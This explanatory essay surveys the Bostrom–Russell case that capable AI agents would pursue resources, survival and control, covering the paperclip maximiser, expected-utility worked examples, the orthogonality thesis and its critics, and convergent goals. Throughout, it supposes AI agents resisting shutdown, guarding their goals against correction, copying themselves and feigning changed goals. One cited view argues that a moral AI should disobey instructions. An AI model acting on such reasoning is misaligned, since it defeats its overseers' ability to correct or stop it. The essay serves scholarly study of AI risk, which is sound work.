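# Bostrom's and Russell's arguments that capable AI agents would seek resources, survival and control

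## The argument in outline and the ideas it uses

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, have both argued that a very capable AI system could threaten people without any malice toward them. A system can usually do its task better with more resources, and it can't continue the task once someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to gather resources, stay in operation and keep people from interfering, even if its designers never gave it the goal of surviving. Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence, a term that is now widely used.

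The best-known illustration comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field. If this machine ran one factory, a second would roughly double its output, so it would have a reason to seek land, steel, electricity and the money to pay for them. It would then have the same reason to build a third. If its owners decided they had enough paperclips and shut the plant, production would stop, so the machine would have a reason to prevent the shutdown or to keep the owners from ever attempting it. The owners might instead reprogram it to make staples. It would then make few paperclips, so it would also have a reason to protect its present goal.

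The argument does not assume that the AI dislikes people. In Bostrom's example, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the machine's goals, and it turns first the whole Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. He chose paperclips as an example of a completely arbitrary goal.

### Agents, goals and expected utility

The paperclip machine is an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions because it expects them to bring about certain outcomes. Paperclips are its final goal, which it wants for its own sake. Factories, steel and an uninterrupted power supply are instrumental goals, which it wants because they help it reach another goal. "Want" need not imply any feeling here. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, compares instrumental goals to filing a tax return. Most people have good reason to file, because not filing causes trouble that would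 disrupt their other plans, but we wouldn't say that humans have a drive to fill in tax forms.

Agents rarely know for certain what their actions will lead to, so they need a way to weigh uncertain results. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

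EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the action, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent takes a, and U(o) is the utility of o. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose the paperclip machine's utility is the number of paperclips it makes over the next ten years, and its one factory makes a million a year. If it carries on, it will make 10 million. It could instead halt production for two years to build a second factory, with a 0.75 probability of success. If construction succeeds, two factories will run for eight years and make 16 million paperclips. If it fails, the original factory will make 8 million in that time. The expected utility of building is 0.75 × 16 million + 0.25 × 8 million = 14 million, which is more than 10 million, so the machine chooses to build.

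If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the owners close the whole operation on the first day, expected output falls to 0.9 × 14 million = 12.6 million. Removing that risk would raise expected output by 1.4 million paperclips, so the machine will prefer to remove it whenever doing so reduces production by less than that. The utility function has no term for factories or survival; the machine favours them only because they raise expected output. Different numbers can reverse the result. With a horizon of three years and no risk of closure, carrying on with one factory yields 3 million paperclips and building yields an expected 1.75 million, so the machine does not build.

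Bostrom and Russell both define intelligence without reference to any particular goal. Bostrom uses the word to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell measures a machine's intelligence by how well its actions are likely to serve whatever objectives it has. On either definition, a machine's intelligence indicates how well it pursues its goal but nothing about what that goal is.

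### How the argument developed

Russell traces the worry to the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 1960, soon after seeing a checkers program learn to play far better than the man who wrote it, Wiener warned that people who give their purposes to a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

Bostrom's 2003 paper contributed the paperclip machine example and one part of the later argument. He argued that an agent whose top goal is X will not rationally turn itself into an agent that wants Y, because that would make X less likely. He found this reassuring at the time, because it meant that a superintelligence that started out friendly would not deliberately rid itself of its friendliness. He did not yet argue that agents with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources.

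The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the general case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They would try to improve themselves, protect their utility functions and their own existence, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. When he presented the paper in March 2008, in a talk he later posted as a transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. He said the robot would act to prevent being turned off, because it could then play no more chess, which is a very bad outcome by its own standards. It would also try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, behaving "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

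Omohundro also expected such systems to maximise expected utility, based on a theorem from economics that goes back to John von Neumann. He argued that an agent that does not behave as if it were maximising expected utility can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles indefinitely, spending time and energy without ever ending up better off. Competitors exploit only the weaknesses they have already found, but Omohundro thought a system that could examine and rewrite itself would look for all its weaknesses and remove those it could fix without using too many resources. Bostrom later made a weaker claim, noting that an agent may lose little by keeping some inconsistent beliefs if it does not expect to meet a shrewd bookmaker.

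Omohundro expected listeners to accept the point and start designing safer systems, but many did not. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled that audience members had stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him, although his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic.

In a 2012 paper, Bostrom credited Omohundro's work as pioneering but objected to the word "drive", and he recast the argument as two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* presented both ideas to general readers.

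Russell came to the subject as an AI researcher. The first edition of the AI textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, published in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 he had decided that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. That November he told an audience of mostly retired non-scientists at an art museum in south London that success in building superintelligent AI would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last. He repeated the point in the *Huffington Post* in April 2014, in an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

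Russell came closest to Bostrom's reasoning in November 2014, in an exchange on the website Edge. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, had described the fear of an AI takeover as a kind of religious mythology that distracts from the practical problem of stopping people from doing harm with machines. In his comment on the discussion, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Russell set machine consciousness aside and located the danger in "the ability to make high-quality decisions". He gave two reasons, which AI Impacts reproduces in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. First, a machine's utility function may not match human values, which are at best very hard to pin down. Second, any sufficiently capable system will prefer to secure its own existence and to acquire physical and computational resources, because these help it succeed in its assigned task. *Human Compatible*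 developed the point into a criticism of the way the whole field builds machines.

### The six premises

Assembled from both authors, the case runs as follows.

1. Capable AI systems will be goal-directed agents.
2. Intelligence does not fix what an agent's goals are.
3. The goals these agents have will differ from what people want.
4. Most goals give an agent reason to seek resources, survival and control.
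5. Agents will act on that reason.
6. Their doing so will conflict seriously with human interests.

An agent that fits premise 3 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its designers or users did not intend and would not want. "Control" in premise 4 covers freedom from interference and, more broadly, power, which is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Power over people, a narrower idea, enters the argument at premise 6.

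Bostrom and Russell support premise 1 in different ways. Bostrom predicts that a general superintelligence could make its own plans, so it may be more accurate to regard it as an autonomous agent than as a tool. Russell says engineers already build machines to optimise an objective that people specify completely in advance, a practice he calls the standard model. He finds the same approach in control theory, economics, operations research and statistics.

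Premise 2 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Russell hardly needs to argue for it, since on his account machines have no objectives of their own and receive them from people. He argues mainly for premise 3, that people have no reliable way to ensure that a machine's objectives match their own. Bostrom discusses premise 3 more briefly in his two papers. He describes the programmers' mistake in the paperclip story, and remarks that a superintelligence caring only about the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, and Bostrom says explicitly that it does not imply that any particular goal is easy to install.

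Bostrom and Russell both defend premise 4. Bostrom goes through five categories of instrumental goal, while Russell usually gives a one-line argument, such as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which the podcast 80,000 Hours quotes. Premise 5 is already part of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, in which he moves from saying that certain things would help an agent to saying that many agents are likely to pursue them. He adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it.

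On premise 6, Bostrom observes that people could be a threat to such an agent and are certainly a physical resource. An agent devoted to calculating pi might cooperate with people while that served its goal, then act against them once it expected to calculate more decimals without them. Russell argues that if people give the wrong objective to a machine more intelligent than they are, the machine achieves the objective and they lose. Neither regards this outcome as inevitable. Bostrom allows that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that cares about human welfare, but concludes that nobody should take safe behaviour for granted.

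Bostrom and Russell start from opposite assumptions about how much is known of an AI's goal. Bostrom asks what anyone could predict about a superintelligence while knowing virtually nothing about its final goal. Designers who had managed to give it the goal they chose could predict that it would pursue that goal, and a digital copy of a human brain might have inherited human motives. Without either kind of knowledge, one can still ask what would help an agent achieve almost any goal. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on the same few means being useful for a great many possible goals.

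Russell starts with a known goal, one that people wrote down, and worries about what they left out. A machine that optimises the few quantities named in its objective will often push other quantities to extreme values, and people may care about some of those. Premise 4 implies that the omission would be hard to correct, since a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop anyone from changing the objective or switching the machine off.

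Bostrom and Russell therefore propose different remedies. In 2003 Bostrom wanted designers to give a superintelligence a philanthropic top goal, which he expected it to keep because it would be reluctant to change its goals. Russell would rather build machines that pursue people's objectives but remain uncertain what those objectives are. He argues that such machines would ask permission, accept correction and let people switch them off.

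## Can a highly intelligent system have any goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. It is his answer to a common objection to the paperclip machine, that anything clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to see that paperclips aren't worth it. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", which means that an agent's position on one axis gives no information about its position on the other.

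Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to an end, and a search for the best plan can serve any goal. For example, the search methods that make a computer strong at chess also work for the variant in which players try to lose all their pieces.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal counts as an agent's own only if it is connected to the agent's decisions, and that connection takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. None of these exceptions applies to a superintelligence with a simple goal such as making paperclips.

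### Belief, desire and rationality

A superintelligence would learn many truths, perhaps including truths about what is worth doing, and those beliefs might move it to pursue good goals. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't motivate action. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. Similarly, on Hume's view, a person who believes that giving to charity is good will give only if she has some desire that giving would satisfy.

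Philosophers still disagree about whether beliefs can motivate on their own, and Bostrom doesn't want the thesis to depend on the answer. He argues that even if some beliefs can, the thesis could still hold if an agent can have other desires strong enough to override them, or if an agent can become arbitrarily intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It could also hold if it is possible to build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire, and to make it pursue any given goal. Bostrom doesn't argue at length for any of these possibilities, but an opponent who relies on motivating beliefs has to rule out all three.

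Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality, using an example from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. On any other day, he would rather face agony next Tuesday than a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and says only that the man need not be unintelligent. The man could, for example, be excellent at planning around his preference.

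*The domain of orthogonality*, an online essay, adds the qualification that the man would be planning very badly if his goal were to suffer as little as possible over his whole life. That is true, but he doesn't have that goal, and nothing in Parfit's story would stop him from planning well for someone who did.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes a similar point in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article he edited. Suppose aliens credibly offered a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips, and they would remember to eat and to do useful research. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning without being paid. Yudkowsky's strong version of the thesis is that such an agent faces no difficulty beyond those of the task itself. This version would be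 false if the agent could keep its goal only by failing to notice how pointless the goal was, and if that blind spot made the agent worse at other kinds of thinking.

### Armstrong's defence

The most detailed argument for the thesis comes from Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute. His *General Purpose Intelligence* begins by conceding that the thesis is false if taken literally. For example, an agent might want to prove a statement constructed so that a more intelligent version of itself could not prove it, and becoming more intelligent would then prevent it from achieving its goal. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, along with goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check. He then defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less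 any final goal. Less intelligent agents need no separate argument, because an agent can always be made less capable.

Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent that no real computer can run. AIXI works with whatever reward signal its designer chooses, so if it were rewarded for paperclips, it would pursue them about as well as anything could. Armstrong then imagines giving a similar super-agent the job of designing a machine that could exist in our universe and would serve the same goal. If it succeeds, a real machine with that goal is possible. Someone who denies that such a machine is possible for a particular goal must believe that a designer with unlimited intelligence and resources would fail. They must also believe that a human society would fail, even with a strong motive, huge resources and a million years to try.

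He then considers which goals people could give an AI of human ability. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and he thinks it reasonable that an AI could have any goal that some human has had. To extend the argument beyond human goals, he notes that people will do almost anything with a gun to their head. A designer could put both the gunman and the victim into one program. A simple component would measure progress towards the chosen goal and threaten to erase the rest, while a capable component would value its own survival above everything. It's debatable whether the chosen goal is the program's final goal, since the capable component's only goal is survival, but the difference may not matter much for predicting what the program will do.

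Armstrong considers the thesis most vulnerable when applied to superintelligence, because the process that produces a superintelligence might rule out some goals. An opponent could claim that large categories of goals are unreachable, or, more strongly, that every superintelligence people design will end up with one of a small set of goals. Armstrong responds to the stronger claim by arguing that designers who wanted a particular goal would do everything they could to keep it from drifting. The claim is true only if all of them fail, even those who saw the drift coming. He also asks why design mistakes would narrow the range of goals rather than widen it.

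His best argument uses an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the likely consequences of actions. A human-level AI with any goal could be connected to an Oracle, ask it what each available action would lead to, and pick the action that serves its goal best. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with that goal. So if the thesis is false, nobody can build an Oracle. An opponent might reply that a wise enough Oracle would see what the questions were for and refuse to answer. But then only systems with approved goals could have the ability to predict consequences, which is a strange restriction on such a general skill.

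Armstrong says his arguments make the thesis more likely to be true of agents that people could build, but don't prove it. He also says they work less well against the weaker claim that some goals are unreachable.

### Reflecting on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom defines it but deny that it supports his conclusion. They reconstruct the wider argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon object that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. A system would need general intelligence to escape human control, and general intelligence covers everything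 people can do with their minds, including asking whether a task is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the word has two meanings, the argument is invalid, and if it has one meaning throughout, they think one of the premises is false.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with games. A chess program considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to start thinking about its electricity supply, its off switch and its opponents' psychology. People often widen their view in this way. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who fear such a system expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it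 off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't expect it to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why it would realise the first two things but not the third, and call the distinction arbitrary.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the line isn't arbitrary. He agrees that a superintelligence could consider any thought a human can, but considering a thought doesn't mean accepting it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, for example. When the Go machine considers whether it would be better to keep its promises, the answer depends on what "better" means. If it means "wins more games", then keeping a promise is no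 better, all else being equal. If it means "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the machine may agree that keeping promises is better and still have no reason to care.

The same goes for the machine's final goal, because it can judge another goal only by the one it already has. Häggström does think it would switch in special circumstances. He imagines a more powerful AI that captures the paperclip machine and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. Switching goals would produce more paperclips, so the machine switches. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) points out that such cases refute only a strong version of the thesis,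 on which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment. They don't refute the weaker claim that nearly every pairing is possible in some environment.

The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks Müller and Cannon have misread the thesis. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, he says Bostrom separates intelligence from final goals but not from the ability to reason about morality. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no wish to act on them.

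But people do revise their goals on reflection, which is harder to explain away. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. That seems doubtful, since hunger strikers can put a cause ahead of food. He also suggests that humans and AI systems may differ in this respect. Häggström admits that his reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he is defending.

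Their replies show that an agent with one fixed final goal could think about that goal very intelligently and still keep it, but not that capable AI systems will have goals of that kind. Müller and Cannon's objection still partly applies to agents whose goals are numerous, vague and open to revision, as people's are. However, Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

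### Objective moral truth

Häggström's reply also assumes that the machine would not feel bound by any standard beyond its own goal. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that, in that case, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to, and would be obliged to disobey instructions that conflicted with them. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a more specific proposal by the philosopher David Pearce, who thinks that pain and pleasure themselves reveal what is bad and good. An AI that could examine its own pain and pleasure would then learn the moral facts directly, but a machine that felt neither would not learn them this way.

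Häggström argues that the existence of an objective morality is enough only if any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it and learning it compels the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and accepts that, if it held, the paperclip machine would probably give up its goal of making paperclips.

The most doubtful part is the claim that moral judgements compel action. Motivational internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it. As *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines it, that motivation may be minimal, so it might not outweigh an overriding desire for paperclips. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41 per cent favoured internalism, while 45 per cent favoured the opposing view. The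 figures don't show how many hold both realism and internalism, but Dung expects realists to be less inclined to internalism than others.

He also argues that internalism wouldn't help even if it were true. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no pull to follow it. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say that her moral judgements aren't sincere or that she doesn't fully grasp the words she uses. They could say the same of a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips. They could then deny that its statement was a moral judgement, but internalism would give them no reason to expect it to stop killing.

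Yudkowsky identifies a view that does contradict the orthogonality thesis, which is that any being that understands what is right must be motivated by it. Even if defenders of this view insist that the paperclip machine doesn't truly understand morality, the machine might still predict very accurately what people will say and think about right and wrong, and it would be no less powerful. Bostrom similarly argues that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, a superb planner might lack whatever faculty full comprehension requires. To threaten the thesis, an objector therefore has to show that a system without moral motivation would be worse at prediction or planning.

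Objective morality would not necessarily protect people either. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. An AI that followed it would have reason to convert matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains produce pleasure very inefficiently. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order, and concludes that the possibility of its being true lowers the risk from AI but does not remove it.

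### Possible goals and likely goals

Everything so far concerns which agents could exist. The orthogonality thesis can be written as follows:

For nearly every level of intelligence i and final goal g, at least one possible agent has both i and g.

Estimating the danger from real systems requires a different quantity, P(g | i, m), the probability that an agent of intelligence i has goal g if engineers build it by method m. The thesis doesn't determine this probability, because it would be true whether 999 or only one in every 1,000 superintelligences that people might realistically build cared about human welfare.

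Yudkowsky says explicitly that the thesis is about all possible designs, not just those researchers will want to build. It implies that both a benevolent superintelligence and a paperclip maximiser are possible. One of his arguments is that the number of possible minds is enormous. If specifying a mind takes a million binary digits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, any of which might have a given property. This is a reasonable argument that such a mind is possible, but it doesn't show that engineers are likely to build one, since they don't pick minds at random.

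The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, but it is easy to misread as a claim about what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this to the name, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In the essay's small poll, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. Published work can also blur the distinction. After citing Bostrom and Hume, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) states that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter", but the thesis supports only the claim that they might not.

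There are reasons to expect some correlation between intelligence and goals. The forum essay notes that nearly all developers want AI that is compatible with people, and that a system might be unable to model social behaviour well without a real sense of social responsibility. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose view Dung discusses, argues that learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to other features depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, moral abilities may come with general intelligence by default. Dung replies that moral ability doesn't bring moral motivation. This is enough to defend the possibility of an amoral superintelligence, but it doesn't settle how often moral ability and moral motivation would develop together.

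Intelligence could also be correlated with unwelcome goals. Bostrom remarks that simple goals, such as making paperclips, would be easier to build into an AI than human values. This is a claim about which goals are likely, and it needs its own evidence.

Dung finds some support for the independence of intelligence and goals in reinforcement learning. This method trains a system to get a high score from a reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour. Engineers can train systems to score highly under almost any such rule, including badly chosen ones. Some systems trained on video games have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing as intended. Dung leaves open whether the broad competence of a superintelligence could also come from almost any reward function. If it couldn't, a system's abilities would place some limits on its goals.

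Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks the limits are severe. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models, because they absorb human values and knowledge from the same texts. A model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory won't suggest human flesh as a raw material. He adds that an agent with a single overriding goal would face too many possible plans to consider. Even a chess game with 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns can be played in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways. He says people and language models manage because their many values direct them to what is relevant.

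Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen, since programs whose only objective is to win now beat every human player. The shortcuts they use to judge which positions are promising serve that objective and are not rival values. The real world is far less orderly than a chessboard, but that shows only that an agent needs better shortcuts there. Heylighen's point about language models is more serious. However, it concerns what training tends to produce, so it bears on which goals particular systems are likely to have, not on which goals are possible.

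Premise 2 is weaker than the full orthogonality thesis. It requires only that high intelligence doesn't guarantee goals people could live with, so a few possible combinations of high intelligence and dangerous goals would be enough to establish it. Armstrong's arguments make it hard to deny that such combinations are possible. The main way to rebut them is to show that bad goals make a system less capable, or that moral knowledge compels every mind that has it to act morally, and critics have so far shown neither. The premise is therefore well supported, though not proved.

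The orthogonality thesis does little on its own to show that AI is dangerous. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) pairs it with a separate premise he calls alignment difficulty, which says that it is hard to give an agent the intended values, or at least to be confident of having done so before using it. Tarsney is unsure whether this premise is true. Premise 3 fills the same role in the six-premise argument, and the orthogonality thesis can't replace it.

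## Bostrom's five convergent goals

The orthogonality thesis puts almost no limit on a superintelligence's final goal, so it gives almost no help in predicting what the machine would do. Bostrom's second thesis, which offers some help, is that "several instrumental values can be identified which are convergent". An instrumental value, or instrumental goal, is convergent if achieving it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom further infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals. He discusses five: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals from being changed), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition.

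In a 2014 essay for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher compares these goals to what Daniel Dennett calls "good tricks" in evolution. Eyesight, for example, is useful in nearly all environments, so very different lines of animals have evolved it. But a good trick can be useless in some places. Some fish in dark caves, for instance, have lost their eyes.

Bostrom avoided Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests a felt pull, such as hunger, which willpower sometimes overcomes. An agent can pursue an instrumental goal without any such pull, and has no reason to continue once it stops expecting the goal to help. An agent with a drive to survive would try to survive even when survival was useless, which Bostrom's thesis does not predict. He attaches conditions to all five goals.

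### Self-preservation

Suppose an agent's final goal concerns the future. If the agent still exists then, it can usually do something to bring the goal about, so it has a reason to keep existing. Most people also value survival for its own sake, but an AI need not. The strength of the reason depends on a difference between two probabilities:

P(goal achieved | agent continues) − P(goal achieved | agent stops)

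A paperclip machine's survival helps its goal a great deal if nobody would replace the machine. Survival makes no difference if an agent can do nothing more for its goal, and it works against the goal if the goal is to be destroyed. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the case of two AIs with the same goal, where the less capable one might decide to destroy itself so that the stronger one can take over. Bostrom claims only that agents would care about their survival "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions.

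Copying also makes the survival of any single instance matter less. A program that can move to another computer, or run as many exact duplicates, loses little when one machine shuts down. Bostrom imagines populations of such agents swapping memories, downloading skills and rewriting their own personalities. It might then make more sense to tell them apart by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. Copying would not make such an AI easier to turn off, though. Even if one copy is expendable because a thousand others are doing the same work, an operator who tries to stop them all still threatens the goal, and making spare copies is one way to guard against that.

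Thorstad (2026) raises a different difficulty in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Bostrom's thesis considers one goal at a time, but an agent may have many, and what helps with one may hinder another. For example, the paperclip machine facing a 10 per cent risk of closure stood to gain 1.4 million expected paperclips by removing that risk. If it also wants to respect its owners' decisions, and counts interfering with them as a loss of 2 million paperclips, it will leave the risk in place. Thorstad concludes that nobody can infer resistance to shutdown without assumptions about what else the agent wants and how much weight it gives each goal. That is right, but in this example the machine holds back only because of the extra goal, and designers would have to install that goal with enough weight to outweigh the gain in paperclips.

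### Goal-content integrity

An agent is more likely to work towards its present final goal in the future if it still has that goal, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to it. Bostrom regards keeping the goal as more fundamental than survival. For example, if someone deleted one of ten copies of the paperclip machine, the other nine would go on making paperclips, but none would if someone rewrote the goal in all ten.

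A new goal may also be the opposite of the old one, as in Omohundro's example of a malicious arsonist who gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. An agent can have reason to resist even a mild addition to its goals. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The argument covers only final goals. An agent will readily change its instrumental goals when it learns something new. For example, if the price of steel doubles, it may seek another metal that would do the same job.

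Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent would deliberately change its own final goals. If potential partners will only deal with an agent they trust, and can inspect its goals, it could win their trust by making promise-keeping a final goal. Others may care what its goals are, and the agent may gain by pleasing them. Häggström's captor, who offers 10¹⁷ paperclips in exchange for a change of goal, is an example. An agent might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. If part of its utility function takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never apply, that part may not be worth storing.

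Omohundro had already listed storage as an exception in 2008. He credits a second exception to Carl Shulman: an agent could make itself value revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, and let others see that it had done so, giving them a reason not to harm it. His third exception was a curiosity, an agent whose utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function is zero. Such an agent does best by overwriting that function with zero.

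Danaher finds the trust example odd because he would expect the agent to keep its old goal and only pretend to its partners that it had changed. It probably would if the pretence worked, but Bostrom's example assumes that the partners can verify the change. Danaher's other worry is harder to dismiss. Bostrom's wider case treats final goals as stable and overwhelming, and it loses some force if agents have many occasions to trade them away. In most of these examples, changing its final goal helps the agent achieve its present one, so the exceptions follow from the same reasoning as the rule. But someone who knew nothing of the agent's circumstances couldn't say whether that reasoning would lead it to keep its goal or change it.

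People are much more willing to let their goals change. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may still decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake later. Bostrom suggests that such a person may already value becoming someone who cares in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent and accept the change of goals that comes with it. He also thinks people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are.

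### Better thinking and better tools

Bostrom expects many agents to want to reason better and to know more, because better decisions make success more likely. In decision theory, a piece of information is worth the expected utility of choosing with it minus the expected utility of choosing without it. Suppose the paperclip machine could find out in advance whether an attempt to build its second factory will succeed. Without knowing, it builds, and expects 14 million paperclips over ten years. If it knew, it would build only when construction was going to succeed, which has a probability of 0.75 and yields 16 million. Otherwise it would carry on with one factory and make 10 million:

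0.75 × 16 million + 0.25 × 10 million = 14.5 million

The machine should therefore give up no more than half a million paperclips to get the answer. Over a three-year horizon the answer is worth nothing, because the machine wouldn't build a second factory in either case. Even a successful one would leave it with 2 million paperclips instead of 3 million.

In this model, information can be worthless but never harmful. Bostrom notes that the model assumes other agents can't see into the agent's mind, and that the agent doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. Real agents may violate both assumptions, and some might have a final goal of staying ignorant of certain facts.

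Intelligence also has drawbacks, and an agent with reliable advisers may need little of its own. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. By contrast, an agent with open-ended goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would value extra intelligence very highly, because it might allow the agent to shape the whole future.

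Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement. A system that makes its algorithms more efficient performs better from then on, so it would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If designers gave it a revulsion to altering its own code, it might build a second program to do the work instead. But he saw that a careless improvement could change the system's goals, and he expected such systems to study themselves closely before making changes. Cognitive enhancement and goal-content integrity can therefore conflict. An agent that couldn't tell which changes were safe would have some reason not to modify itself.

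Technological perfection means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values. A software agent might seek faster algorithms, and one that builds things might seek cheaper materials. The gain has to outweigh the effort and resources needed to develop the technology, learn to use it and integrate it with existing systems. A more efficient technology can also conflict with an agent's goals. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers who expected to lose their livelihoods had good reason to oppose them.

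Bostrom's main case here is a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals that can decide alone what happens in the world. It would have reason to perfect the technologies that helped it shape the world, probably including self-replicating spacecraft. But it might not develop a technology if it foresaw no use for it, discounted the future so heavily that the investment wasn't worthwhile, had promised not to develop it, or had a final goal that ruled it out. If it wasn't sure of staying in control, it might also avoid inventions that would help rebels. And it would lack a common present-day motive for developing technology, the fear that a rival will develop it first.

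### Resource acquisition

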